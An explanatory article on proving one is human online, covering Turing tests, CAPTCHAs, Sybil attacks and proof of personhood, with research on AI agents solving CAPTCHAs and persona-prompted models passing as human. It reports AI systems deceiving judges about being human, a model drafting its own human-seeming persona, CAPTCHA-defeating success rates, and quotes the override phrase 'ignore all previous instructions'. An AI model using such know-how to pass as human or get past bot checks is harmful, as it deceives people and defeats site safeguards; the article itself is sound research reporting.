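# Proving you are human online after AI has learned to imitate puzzles, humor and emotion

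## What can it mean to prove that you are human online?

Websites and their users often want some assurance that a human is at the other end of a connection, but they have little direct evidence. A web server receives only data (clicks, typed text, perhaps a picture or a voice), and a program can send the same data thousands of times under thousands of names. Website operators have used tests to address this since the 1990s and are still adding them. In October 2026, the social network X expanded its campaign against spam bots by making flagged accounts complete a test meant to show that the user is a real person, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026).

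Many of these checks are behavioral tests, in which a person or program judges whether someone is human by how they solve a puzzle, hold a conversation, make a joke or show feeling. AI systems now imitate most of these behaviors well enough that passing such a test is no longer reliable evidence of being human. Researchers and companies have therefore turned to proof of personhood, which is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real person who has not already enrolled. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argued for one form of it in *Personhood credentials*, a digital credential that lets its holder show a website that they are a person without revealing which person.

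### Where testing by behavior comes from

The older of two models comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a clearer one, so he described an "imitation game". An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. The answers are typewritten so that the interrogator can't judge by voice or appearance. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The modern Turing test is a simpler version in which a judge converses by text and must say which party is human.

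Turing also foresaw that an interrogator might set arithmetic problems, expecting to identify the machine by its accuracy. He replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. Behavioral tests in general have this problem, because a machine's builder can study whatever sign the judge relies on.

The second model is the CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defined it as a program that can generate and grade tests which most humans can pass and current computer programs cannot, so the judge is a computer. Yahoo had people read a distorted word before it gave them a free email account. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise as economic, because the task takes much less effort for a person than for software, which matters to anyone registering thousands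 of accounts.

The 2003 definition deliberately included the word "current". Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that nobody can prove a program unable to pass a test that humans pass, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is such a program. A designer can only offer evidence that the program is hard to write. That evidence has weakened, and Rijo reports that software now passes these tests faster than people do.

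Von Ahn and colleagues gave an online poll as one example of why CAPTCHAs are needed. In November 1999, the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science and logged voters' network addresses to stop anyone from voting twice. Students at Carnegie Mellon found a way around this and wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times. Students at MIT had their own program running the next day. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

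### Five questions inside one

The students who stuffed that poll were human. A puzzle on every ballot would have stopped their programs, but a patient student could still have solved one puzzle after another and voted each time. The poll needed one vote per person, and a check that some human is present does not supply that. "Are you human?" runs together at least five questions:

- Presence: is a person there now?
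- Uniqueness: is this person enrolled only once?
- Continuity: is it the same person as last time?
- Identity: is it a particular, named person?
- Authorization: did a person authorize what a machine is doing?

A CAPTCHA is meant to show only that a person is present during the test. Even a correct result doesn't show who is using the account afterward, because the person who passed can hand it to a program a minute later.

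It is hard to prove that each online identity belongs to a different person. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer that knows others only through messages could tell whether two of them were really distinct. He argued that the only direct way is to set a task that a single party could not perform alone, and to test everyone simultaneously. Otherwise one party can finish the first challenge and take the next under a new name. He concluded that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different party, somebody can always present several, except under conditions that no large network meets. In the same way, one patient student can solve puzzle after puzzle under different names. Douceur's argument also helps explain why proposals for proof of personhood so often rely either on an issuer (a body that checks people and gives out credentials) or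 on a physical fact, such as that a person has one body. *Proof-of-Personhood*, by Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, takes the second approach, proposing gatherings where each attendee receives exactly one digital token and nobody has to give a name.

Engineers have long known how to provide continuity with passwords and cryptographic keys. Douceur remarked that most earlier research on electronic identity had dealt with persistence and unforgeability, not distinctness. A secret key shows very reliably that whoever holds it today has the same key that was used yesterday. It does not stop the holder from generating a second key or selling the first.

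Proving identity in the everyday sense, as a named person with a legal existence, is a further step that many services don't need. In *Digital Identity Guidelines*, Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues (2025) set out the rules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for government websites. They note that one person can have several digital identities and that the service may not know the real person behind any of them. They allow anonymous or pseudonymous accounts when a service doesn't need to know who the person is. Services that do need to know use what the enrollment volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) calls identity proofing, in which an applicant supplies evidence of who they are.

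AI agents, which act by themselves on websites and in software, have made authorization a pressing issue. Temoshok and colleagues' rules do not explicitly cover programs that use a service's technical interfaces on somebody's behalf. Adler and colleagues point out that an agent may be open about being an AI and still deceive by claiming to act for a user who does not exist. An agent with a real user may also lack permission for what it is doing. *SoulAuth* (2026), a design for an identity system that covers both humans and long-lived AI systems, separates three questions: who a party is, whether the available evidence proves it, and what that party may do in a given setting. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) argues that giving agents their own proof of personhood would not help, since an agent has no body to count and copying one costs almost nothing.

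Someone can prove that he is human online and still lie about who he is. Suppose a man messages a bank's customer and falsely claims to be her bank manager. He is a real person with only one account on the messaging service, and he is the same man who wrote to her last week. He would pass a perfect test for humans and a perfect test for duplicate accounts, but neither would expose the lie. If he then lets an AI agent do the typing, a person is no longer present, although a real person has authorized the agent. This makes no difference to the customer, who faces the same fraud either way.

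### Sybil attacks, sockpuppets, astroturfing and impersonation

The scammer in that example is committing impersonation, which means posing as a particular real person. The poll-stuffing students carried out a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many by running multiple identities. Douceur, who introduced the term, credits his colleague Brian Zill with suggesting it. A sockpuppet is an account that pretends to be a separate person. Unlike an impersonator's account, it presents someone who, as Adler and colleagues describe it, could exist but does not. Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means faking broad public support with accounts or messages that one party controls.

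On a social network, a Sybil attack often consists of sockpuppets, and astroturfing is one of its uses. All three depend on having many accounts, so a rule of one account per person would hinder them. The rule would do less against impersonation, which needs only one account.

None of the four requires AI. Adler and colleagues note that sockpuppets have historically relied on either simple automation or workers in low-wage countries, each paid to control many personas. Those workers would pass any test of whether a human is present. Checking for machine-written text is not enough either. They also imagine a crowd of AI-run accounts that only repost what real people have written, creating a false impression of popularity with entirely human content.

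### Two errors and four standards

A test for humans can fail by admitting a machine or by rejecting a person. Von Ahn and colleagues formally define such a test using three numbers that separate these errors. At least a fraction α of the human population must be able to pass with a probability greater than β, and any program that passes with a probability greater than η must amount to a solution to a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. The people outside the fraction α are easy to overlook. Von Ahn and colleagues mention one such group, color-blind people, who may do badly on a test that requires telling colors apart.

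Making a test stricter usually keeps out more programs but also turns away more people. Suppose a person solves a given puzzle 90 percent of the time and the best program solves it 10 percent of the time. If the website requires two correct answers in a row, the program's chance of passing drops to 1 percent, but the person's drops to 81 percent, so the site turns away nearly twice as many people. Requiring three correct answers out of five works better, because people pass about 99 percent of the time and the program less than 1 percent. Von Ahn and colleagues showed that repetition can widen any gap between people and programs, though the number of puzzles needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

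A few puzzles are enough while the gap between people and the program is wide. If the program improves to 80 percent, the three-out-of-five rule admits it 94 percent of the time. Bringing both error rates back under 1 percent would take more than two hundred puzzles per visitor. Once the program does as well as people, adding more puzzles cannot distinguish them.

How much of each error a site should accept depends on what lies behind the gate. A discussion forum can live with a few bots, whereas an office that pays out benefits does real harm when it locks out someone entitled to them. But error rates leave out a good deal of what matters, and a fair comparison of methods needs four standards:

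- Privacy: what the service, or whoever issues the proof, learns about the person, and whether anyone can connect one use of it with another.
- Exclusion: who cannot pass or enroll, whether for want of a document, a device, money or good eyesight.
- Resistance to forgery: how hard it is for a machine or a cheat to obtain a pass without being entitled to one.
- Usefulness: whether a genuine pass does anything about the harm in question.

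In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) similarly wanted proof of personhood to be inclusive, equal, secure and private. His standard of inclusion was strict enough to rule out requiring anyone to solve a CAPTCHA. By "equal" he meant one person, one vote, which suits his subject, online democracy. Usefulness is a broader standard than equality because a bank's customer and the readers of a comment page need protection from different things.

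Methods rarely do well on all four. Some services require a selfie with a driver's license. Adler and colleagues think such checks can reveal too much about who a user is when the service only needs to know that the user is a person, and that they leave the service holding sensitive data. AI-generated images can also fool these checks. A paid subscription need not involve an identity document, but it is hardest on people with little money, and fraudsters will pay for one if their scheme earns enough.

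### Passing is not the same as thinking

Whether an AI system thinks or feels is a separate question, and passing or failing any of these tests does not settle it. A program that reads the warped letters in a CAPTCHA has shown only that it can read them, and a person who fails the same test is still able to think.

Turing offered his game as a substitute for asking whether machines think, a question he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that, to count as thinking, a machine would have to write a sonnet out of emotions it really felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that any other person thinks, and that people rely instead on a "polite convention" that everyone does. His argument supports extending the same courtesy to machines that converse well, but it provides no way to measure what they feel. Turing also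 did not treat failing the game as proof that a machine cannot think, since he granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does.

According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), investigators can check an AI system's design against many theories of consciousness without relying on how the system talks, and rival theories often point to compatible indicators. Whether AI systems are conscious remains in dispute, but Leibo, Vezhnevets and Cunningham argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that a society can make practical arrangements without resolving that question, such as deciding whom to sanction when an AI system breaks a contract. Adler and colleagues likewise take no position on the moral status of future AI, and they use "person" to mean a human being.

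## Can puzzles still keep machines out?

Puzzles still slow machines down, but the kinds that most websites use no longer keep them out. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) ran free software on an ordinary laptop against Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used puzzle service, and got through 463 of 500 live sessions. Some newer puzzles stopped nearly every AI agent that researchers tried on them in early 2026, but earlier generations of puzzles once did the same.

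### From warped letters to sliding pieces

The search engine AltaVista deployed the first known CAPTCHA in 1997 to stop programs from flooding its form for submitting web addresses. Spam fell by 95 percent, according to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*. Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters because people could read them far better than software could at the time. As the software improved, designers distorted the letters more, until people struggled to read them too. United Nations University cites a test by the Baymard Institute, a web-usability research firm, in which people failed almost 9 percent of text puzzles on the first attempt, and nearly 30 percent when capital letters mattered. By 2014 programs could read distorted text with more than 99 percent accuracy, according to *Dazed & Confused* (2023) by Searles, Prapty and Tsudik.

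Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009. The service reused visitors' answers as labeled examples from which software could learn. In 2012 Google began replacing the text in the puzzles with photographs from Street View. reCAPTCHA v2, released in 2014, asks visitors to tick a box while it checks their browser and past activity in the background. Visitors who fail that check get a grid of pictures and an instruction such as "select all images with buses". By 2016 Suphannee Sivakorn and two colleagues had a program that solved about 71 percent of the picture challenges.

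Other companies turned to interactive tasks, in which the visitor slides a puzzle piece into a gap, rotates an object or plays a small game. These tasks resisted programs that could only recognize objects, but AI models that can read the instructions, look at the page and work the mouse can solve them. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, found that leading models succeeded 100 percent of the time on a puzzle about picking out an animal, and 80 to 90 percent of the time on one that requires swapping two grid cells to complete a line.

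Each step failed for much the same reason. AI researchers were trying to make machines read text, recognize objects and operate software for reasons unrelated to CAPTCHAs.

By 2023, programs did better than people on most of the puzzles in use. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of types they had found on popular websites, and compared the results with those of the best published attacks.

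| Puzzle | People: time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA picture grid | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha picture grid | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 s | no data | 5.3 s | 96% |

The comparison is a little unfair to people. The programs' figures come from earlier papers that used other samples of puzzles. For distorted text, the researchers had no answer key, so they counted how often people agreed with one another. Agreement rose to 85 percent overall when they ignored capital letters, though the programs needed no such adjustment.

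A year later, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported solving 100 percent of Google's picture challenges, where earlier work had managed 68 to 71 percent. Their image-recognition model's first guess about a picture was right only 82 percent of the time, and in one condition the program needed a median of 13 challenges before Google let it through. But people also had to solve several, and the researchers found no significant difference between the number people needed and the number the program needed. The browser's cookies and history did make a difference, which suggests that by then the background check was doing more than the pictures to separate people from programs.

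### What AI agents could solve in 2025 and 2026

Most of the older attacks used a program trained for one kind of puzzle. Newer experiments mostly connect a general-purpose AI model to software that shows it the page and carries out its clicks. Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, built such a system, Halligan, around OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested it on 2,600 challenges of 26 types, chosen partly for their popularity on the million most-visited websites. Halligan solved 1,577, or 60.7 percent, without training on the puzzles. More than a quarter of its failures were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels off or a count wrong by one.

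*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower success rate for AI. Its benchmark has 225 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3 percent, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0 percent. GPT-4o, the model inside Halligan, solved only 5.7 percent with standard browser-control software. The difference in software explains some of the gap between this and Halligan's 60.7 percent, but the puzzles also differed.

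Sun, Chen and colleagues isolated that effect in *CaptchaAgent* (October 2026). They ran three models on Open CaptchaWorld, first with the standard software and then with their own, which makes the model list every object in the picture and check its plan before clicking. Their software raised success rates by 21 to 26 percentage points, and the best result was 46.8 percent. The three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all date from the first half of 2025. The researchers used them to allow comparison with earlier results, so 46.8 percent does not represent the state of the art in late 2026.

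Newer models do considerably better. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), a benchmark from June. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0 percent on clean pages, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8 percent and GPT-5.4 70.0 percent. The weakest model, Qwen-Max, scored 9.4 percent. Clutter around the puzzle lowered Claude's average to 79.2 percent, and harder versions of five of the puzzles lowered it to 62 percent.

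Scores fell most when Song and colleagues accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with a proper way of reaching it. On the eight puzzle types where they could apply this rule, Claude dropped from 88.0 to 23.8 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 45.0 percent. The rule partly scores how a visitor moves the mouse, which is a different kind of test from a puzzle and has its own weaknesses.

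### Why the rates differ so much

Machines solve some picture-grid puzzles far more reliably than others. In the easier kind, the visitor picks out which of nine separate photographs contain a bus. In the harder kind, a single photograph is cut into 16 squares and the visitor must mark every square that the bus touches. One wrong square makes the whole answer wrong, and it is often debatable whether a sliver of bumper counts. When Sivakorn and Gottlieb gave saved challenges to Claude Sonnet 5, it got 95.5 percent of the nine-picture grids exactly right and 50.5 percent of the 16-square ones. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* found the same weakness in older models, none of which solved more than 2 percent of the 16-square challenges. Roundtable sells a competing way to detect humans, but its result agrees with those of researchers who have no such product to sell.

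Control software and time limits can make a model fail a puzzle, as well as poor vision. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 18 types of puzzle from 2,095 websites. With one kind of control software, every model scored zero on sliders, because the software treated a picture as a single object and could not drag anything inside it. Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 50 percent on the simplest slider when the researchers let it move the mouse directly. In the Roundtable test, GPT-5 passed only 28 percent of trials, largely because it kept reasoning until the puzzle expired. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60 percent.

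An average score also depends on how often each type of puzzle appears in the test. An unusual puzzle that stops every agent protects only the few sites that use it. Wu and colleagues estimated from simulated browsing that the two picture grids make up about 71 percent of the CAPTCHAs a visitor meets, and they weighted their scores accordingly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.2 percent, while a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on 370,000 artificial puzzles scored 49.6 percent.

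A machine that often fails single challenges can still get into a website, because websites let visitors try again. The free software that Sivakorn and Gottlieb used got 58 percent of nine-picture grids exactly right, and 43.5 percent of the 16-square ones. Suppose that tries are independent and one success is enough. A machine with a 58 percent success rate fails three times in a row about 7 percent of the time (0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42), so it passes within three tries about 93 percent of the time. A person who is right 81 percent of the time, as in the 2023 comparison, passes within three tries more than 99 percent of the time. Websites allow retries to spare people frustration, but here they shrink the gap between person and machine from 23 percentage points to about 7. Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut the machine's chance to 20 percent, but turn away nearly half of the people.

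Google may ask for several challenges in a session and may accept a slightly imperfect answer, and the researchers allowed up to 20 challenges per session. Successful sessions took a median of three challenges and 57 seconds. The software passed 99.5 percent of sessions with only nine-picture grids and 88 percent of those with only 16-square grids.

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker. A program that passes one time in ten can open a thousand accounts in ten thousand attempts, if attempts are cheap and the website does not block it first. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that a sound CAPTCHA must keep machines' success rate near zero. By that standard, even GPT-4o's 5.7 percent on Open CaptchaWorld is worrying.

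### The price of getting through

Attackers didn't need AI to get past puzzles. Solving services, also known as CAPTCHA farms, pay people to solve them for customers whose programs need to get past a website's check. A worker who takes 20 seconds per puzzle solves 180 an hour, so at a wage of, say, $2 an hour, each answer costs about 1.1 cents in labor. Making the puzzle harder slows these workers down but doesn't stop them, and it slows down every other visitor too.

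For a while, paying people to solve puzzles was also cheaper than using AI. Halligan cost 2.4 cents per challenge in GPT-4o fees. Claude Sonnet 5, run through a commercial coding assistant, cost Sivakorn and Gottlieb an average of 15 cents for a nine-picture grid and 27 cents for a 16-square one. It took an average of 38 and 84 seconds, respectively, so longer live sessions expired before it finished. United Nations University notes that AI models rented by the query cost more at scale than human solving farms.

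Free models have removed that advantage. The software that got through 92.6 percent of live sessions ran without a dedicated graphics processor and cost nothing per puzzle beyond a negligible amount for electricity. Attackers still have to get past the website's other defenses. United Nations University, whose staff built a solver to test the university's own sites, judged limits on repeated attempts from one network address to be the most effective remaining defense, and such limits would work just as well without a puzzle.

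### Can designers invent better puzzles?

Liu and colleagues think puzzles can still keep machines out if designers look for tasks that people do without thinking and agents do badly, instead of making old puzzles harder. In February 2026 they presented 27 new types of puzzle. Some show a shape that becomes visible only when it moves, while others ask the visitor to count holes, follow an object that passes behind another, or assemble a jigsaw by dragging. People solved 98.8 percent, in 31 seconds on average. The best agent, running GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9 percent, and its run cost $3,122.

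There is a good case for this approach. Programs generate 25 of the 27 puzzle types automatically, so an attacker cannot collect the answers in advance. Longer reasoning barely helped agents solve them, with Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rising from 0.6 percent with minimal reasoning to 3.2 percent with the most. Agents often looked at the right part of the screen but then did the wrong thing, such as pressing "Submit" without having dragged a piece.

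But the scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. They tested candidate types on Gemini 3 Flash and kept only those that it solved less than 30 percent of the time and people solved more than 90 percent of the time. This is a reasonable way to design a defense, but the resulting benchmark shows what one generation of models could not do and is little help in predicting what the next will do. Claude Opus 4.5 already solved 60 percent of the still jigsaws, although it failed on nearly everything else.

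Several of the same researchers had worked on Open CaptchaWorld, where the best agent solved 40.0 percent of the puzzles in 2025. Less than a year later, they reported near-perfect scores on some of its puzzle types and were looking for replacements.

ARC-AGI-3 suggests more directly how long such a gap can last. It is a reasoning test, not a CAPTCHA, in which the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. Like the new puzzles, it relies on interaction that is easy for people and hard for machines. At its launch in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all the environments, while leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.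 In 2024, Plesner and colleagues had called an earlier set of ARC puzzles promising for CAPTCHAs, at a time when people solved 80 percent of them and the best programs 31 percent.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra could pass the 27 new puzzles, let alone in the half minute a person needs. Some of them depend on seeing motion, which a model that receives one screenshot at a time may miss however well it reasons. But a gap of almost 100 points closed in eight months on one setup and mostly closed on the other, so a website that adopts new puzzles should expect to replace them within months. Sun and colleagues recommend roughly the same approach, in which designers rotate the programs that generate puzzles and retire each type as agents catch up. Large providers could afford to do this, but their visitors would have to keep learning new games, and the solving farms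 would learn them too.

### What puzzles cost people

In their campus study, Searles and colleagues ran reCAPTCHA v2 for 13 months on the page where members of a computing school at the University of California, Irvine, create accounts and recover passwords. More than 3,600 people used it without knowing they were in a study. In a survey afterward, 40 percent called the picture version annoying, compared with fewer than 10 percent for the checkbox. The researchers chose these young, technically skilled users knowing that they would probably mind the puzzles less than most people would.

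They also estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA v2, over at least 512 billion sessions. That works out at just under six seconds a session, which is plausible because many visitors only tick a box. The number of sessions is less certain, because they based it on a report of 100 million daily users in 2010 and assumed that figure had held steady since.

In a follow-up to the 2023 comparison, Searles and colleagues found that 174 of 574 paid online workers, or 30 percent, quit a study that involved solving CAPTCHAs. Those who encountered the puzzles while filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve puzzles. Quitting a small paid task is different from abandoning a purchase, so the 30 percent rate does not apply directly to shops. Solving time also rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would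 take about four and a half seconds longer than a 20-year-old.

Puzzles can lock disabled people out altogether. A blind visitor cannot use a picture grid and must rely on an audio version, if the site has one. United Nations University reports that up to half of users give up on audio puzzles. An older study that Searles and colleagues cite found that audio puzzles took an average of 28.4 seconds to solve, compared with 9.8 seconds for distorted text. Audio puzzles also do little to stop machines. Plesner and colleagues cite early work in which programs solved up to 71 percent of them.

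Tremor or paralysis can make it impossible to hit small squares or drag a slider before time runs out, and people with dyslexia or attention disorders may struggle with vague instructions under pressure. Newer puzzles are likely to make these problems worse. According to Sun and colleagues, the tasks that are still hardest for agents include exact counting, precise placement and clicking in a set order. These tasks also require good eyesight, a steady hand and sustained attention.

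## Do conversation and humor still give machines away?

Conversation and humor mostly no longer give machines away in text. People who chat for several minutes with a person and a suitably instructed AI system can no longer reliably tell which is which, and audiences have found AI-written jokes about as funny as human ones. AI writing still contains telltale signs, and software can detect many of them, but people tend to look for the wrong signs.

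The best evidence on conversation comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a set of experiments by two cognitive scientists, released in 2025 and published in a leading journal in May 2026. Each interrogator chatted in two side-by-side windows, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After five minutes at most, the interrogator had to say which was the person. The players were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that speed alone would not expose it.

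Some AI systems received only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave background such as the rules and recent news. Others also received a "persona", an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce 50 percent.

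| System | Prompt | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | minimal | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | none (fixed rules) | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona chose the real person only 27 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They recognized ELIZA in about three games out of four, so inattention alone doesn't explain the result. GPT-4.5 matched their idea of how a person chats better than the real people did. Some of those who mistook ELIZA for a person said that an AI would not have been so rude.

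GPT-4o was tested without the persona, so its low score is a poor measure of its ability. In an earlier and easier version of the test, where the interrogator talks to only one party, people judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77 percent of the time.

### What the interrogators asked

In 61 percent of games, interrogators made small talk, asking about the other party's day, job or similar details. In half, they asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences. Only 12 percent of games included the kind of knowledge and reasoning questions Turing had imagined. A game could include several of these approaches.

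Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the text used to train AI models is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the system's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few interrogators tried either, and those who did may already have been better at the game.

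Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing writing style (27 percent) or the flow of the conversation (23 percent). Their verdicts were more accurate when they paid attention to how directly each party handled questions, or noticed that one of them did not know something. A machine trained on much of the internet sometimes gives itself away by showing more knowledge than a person would have.

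### Objections to the result

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran a second experiment in which 205 Prolific participants played 396 games and had to keep chatting for the full fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Interrogators still identified the real person in only 41 percent of games against GPT-5 and 44 percent against LLaMa. The extra time may have helped a little. Among Prolific participants alone, interrogators picked LLaMa as the human in 65 percent of the short games and 56 percent of the long ones, although a difference of that size could be chance. Fifteen minutes is still brief compared with a fraud that unfolds over weeks, and Jones and Bergen suggest testing conversations of an hour or more.

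The judges had no training, no financial stake in the answer and no chance to practice with feedback, so the experiments do not show what a motivated expert could do. But neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted who would do well. The students did somewhat better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life, yet they still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human 69 percent of the time.

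The format probably makes detection easier than in ordinary life. An interrogator knows that exactly one of the two parties is a machine and can compare them. Someone who receives a message from a stranger has no real person alongside to compare the sender with, and may not suspect a machine at all.

Judges might do better if they knew the person the machine was imitating. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's private messages. They tested it on 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues. When the system competed against the researcher, the judges chose the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. When it competed against a friend who was also imitating the researcher, they chose the system in 7 of 10. Both results are compatible with guessing, and the samples are too small to show whether acquaintance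 helps. The game also assigns a topic to keep players from asking the most obvious questions, such as what one gave the other for a birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which imitations fooled strangers far more easily than acquaintances.

The models depended on a persona, so it is fair to object that they didn't pass on their own. With the minimal prompt, they lost to people in most games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that they perhaps lacked "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". But the need for a persona doesn't protect a website or its users, because anyone who runs a fake account can write a paragraph of instructions.

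A stricter experiment reached the opposite result. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit and used what they take to be Turing's own benchmark. Under it, a machine passes if interrogators do no better against it than against a man posing as a woman. In 37 games of each kind, interrogators identified the players correctly in 16 of the man-woman games (43 percent) and caught OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of the machine games.

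Temtsin and colleagues argue that the five-minute limit had made earlier tests too easy for machines. Their interrogators took an average of 14 minutes to judge the computer, and only four of the 74 games ended within five. But they found no relationship between the length of a game and whether the interrogator was right, and Jones and Bergen's participants did no better than chance with fifteen minutes. The interrogators' success is more likely explained by the machine itself. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and it was prompted to reply "in formal language", use no more than two sentences, and seldom ask a question back. The prompt also called for frequent grammatical errors, which conflicts with writing formally. Jones and Bergen's interrogators caught GPT-4o, which had no persona, in 79 percent of games. In both studies, a general-purpose chatbot with poor instructions was easy to recognize.

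### Tests of newer models

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 are now several generations old. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports the most useful test of a newer model, in which 36 people in Finland played in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026. The researchers had expected the model to fail because much less Finnish than English is available for training, everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language, and most of the Finns who signed up already used AI models. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

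The judges got 17 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and three were undecided. This shows that neither a smaller language nor a long conversation makes the machine obvious. It does not prove that ChatGPT 5.2 is indistinguishable from a Finn, because with so few judges, people's true accuracy could be about two in three.

Segersven and Henttonen also tested the objection about personas by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to write its own persona prompt. It recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations, occasional sarcasm and forgetfulness, and advised against lists and constant friendly agreement. The model evidently had the ability that Bergen had found lacking in earlier models. However, the researchers also told it how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length, an advantage an impostor would not normally have.

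Some subjects may still be harder to fake. Segersven also worked on an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the AI got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Machines may also be easier to detect in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a preliminary Turing test for spoken dialogue, reports that human judges were right 73 percent of the time.

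### Reading a conversation is harder than having one

Most people who encounter an AI-run account on a social network only read what it has written to others. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, reproduced this situation by giving 109 students transcripts of 500 earlier Turing tests. The original interrogators had been right 64.8 percent of the time, but the readers were right only 48.6 percent of the time. The readers judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human 78 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for real people.

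A reader cannot ask a follow-up or trick question, or see how long a reply took. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups, since the interrogators came from social media and the readers from a university. But the readers recognized ELIZA and real people about as well as the interrogators did. They did worse only on the GPT models, which suggests that being unable to ask questions mattered.

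In the same study, GPT-4 also judged the transcripts and was right only 36.4 percent of the time. Machine judges have since improved. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could tell which conversation in a pair was between two humans, using 557 pairs from Jones and Bergen's experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 76 percent, while the original human interrogators were right in 55 percent of the same games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable each word is to a language model, reached 89 percent.

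The persona also deceived the AI models. Claude's accuracy fell from 96 percent without a persona to 59 percent with one, while GPTZero's hardly changed. But GPTZero recognized ELIZA as a machine only 59 percent of the time, whereas Claude and GPT-5.5 always did. GPTZero can classify wording as human when it is statistically unusual for a modern language model, even if the conversation makes no sense.

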